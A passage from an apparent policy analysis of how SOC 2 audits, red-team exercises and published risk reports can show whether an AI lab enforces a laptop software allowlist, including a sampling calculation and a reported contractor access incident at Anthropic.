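Either audit can provide evidence about an allowlist if the company has named it as one of its controls, because the auditor would then look for proof that it operates. But the full SOC 2 report normally goes only to customers and others who sign a confidentiality agreement, so the public learns that the report exists but not what the auditor tested.

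Sampling and exceptions limit even the full report. Suppose that a company has 500 research laptops, that ten of them run the allowlist in audit mode, and that an auditor checks 25 chosen at random. The chance that the sample contains none of the ten is

(475 × 474 × … × 466) ÷ (500 × 499 × … × 491) ≈ 60%

The auditor would more often than not find a perfect record. Although an intruder needs only one of the ten exemptions, an auditor who found them might not count them against the company if a manager had approved them under the company's own procedure.

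Red-team exercises, in which specialists imitate an attacker, test more directly whether defences stop an intruder. RAND wants the team at SL3 to have substantial funding, access to the system's design and code, and employee credentials, so that it can find out what an intruder could do from inside. Anthropic says that outside audits of its early ASL-3 design led to important suggestions, and that it runs simulated attacks to find overlooked weaknesses. The account does not cover how far the attackers got from an employee's laptop, or whether the allowlist slowed them down.

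According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes how a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models. The route stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip and contained the problem within 90 minutes, and nobody took weights or customer data. An allowlist on Anthropic's own laptops would not have prevented this, because the people involved worked for other companies.

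Risk reports may eventually provide better evidence than certificates. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, at least one outside reviewer must evaluate every part of the unredacted report, and the public version must show where the company removed material. A reviewer with that access could ask how many research laptops enforce the allowlist and who has an exemption, and could publish a judgement without publishing the list.
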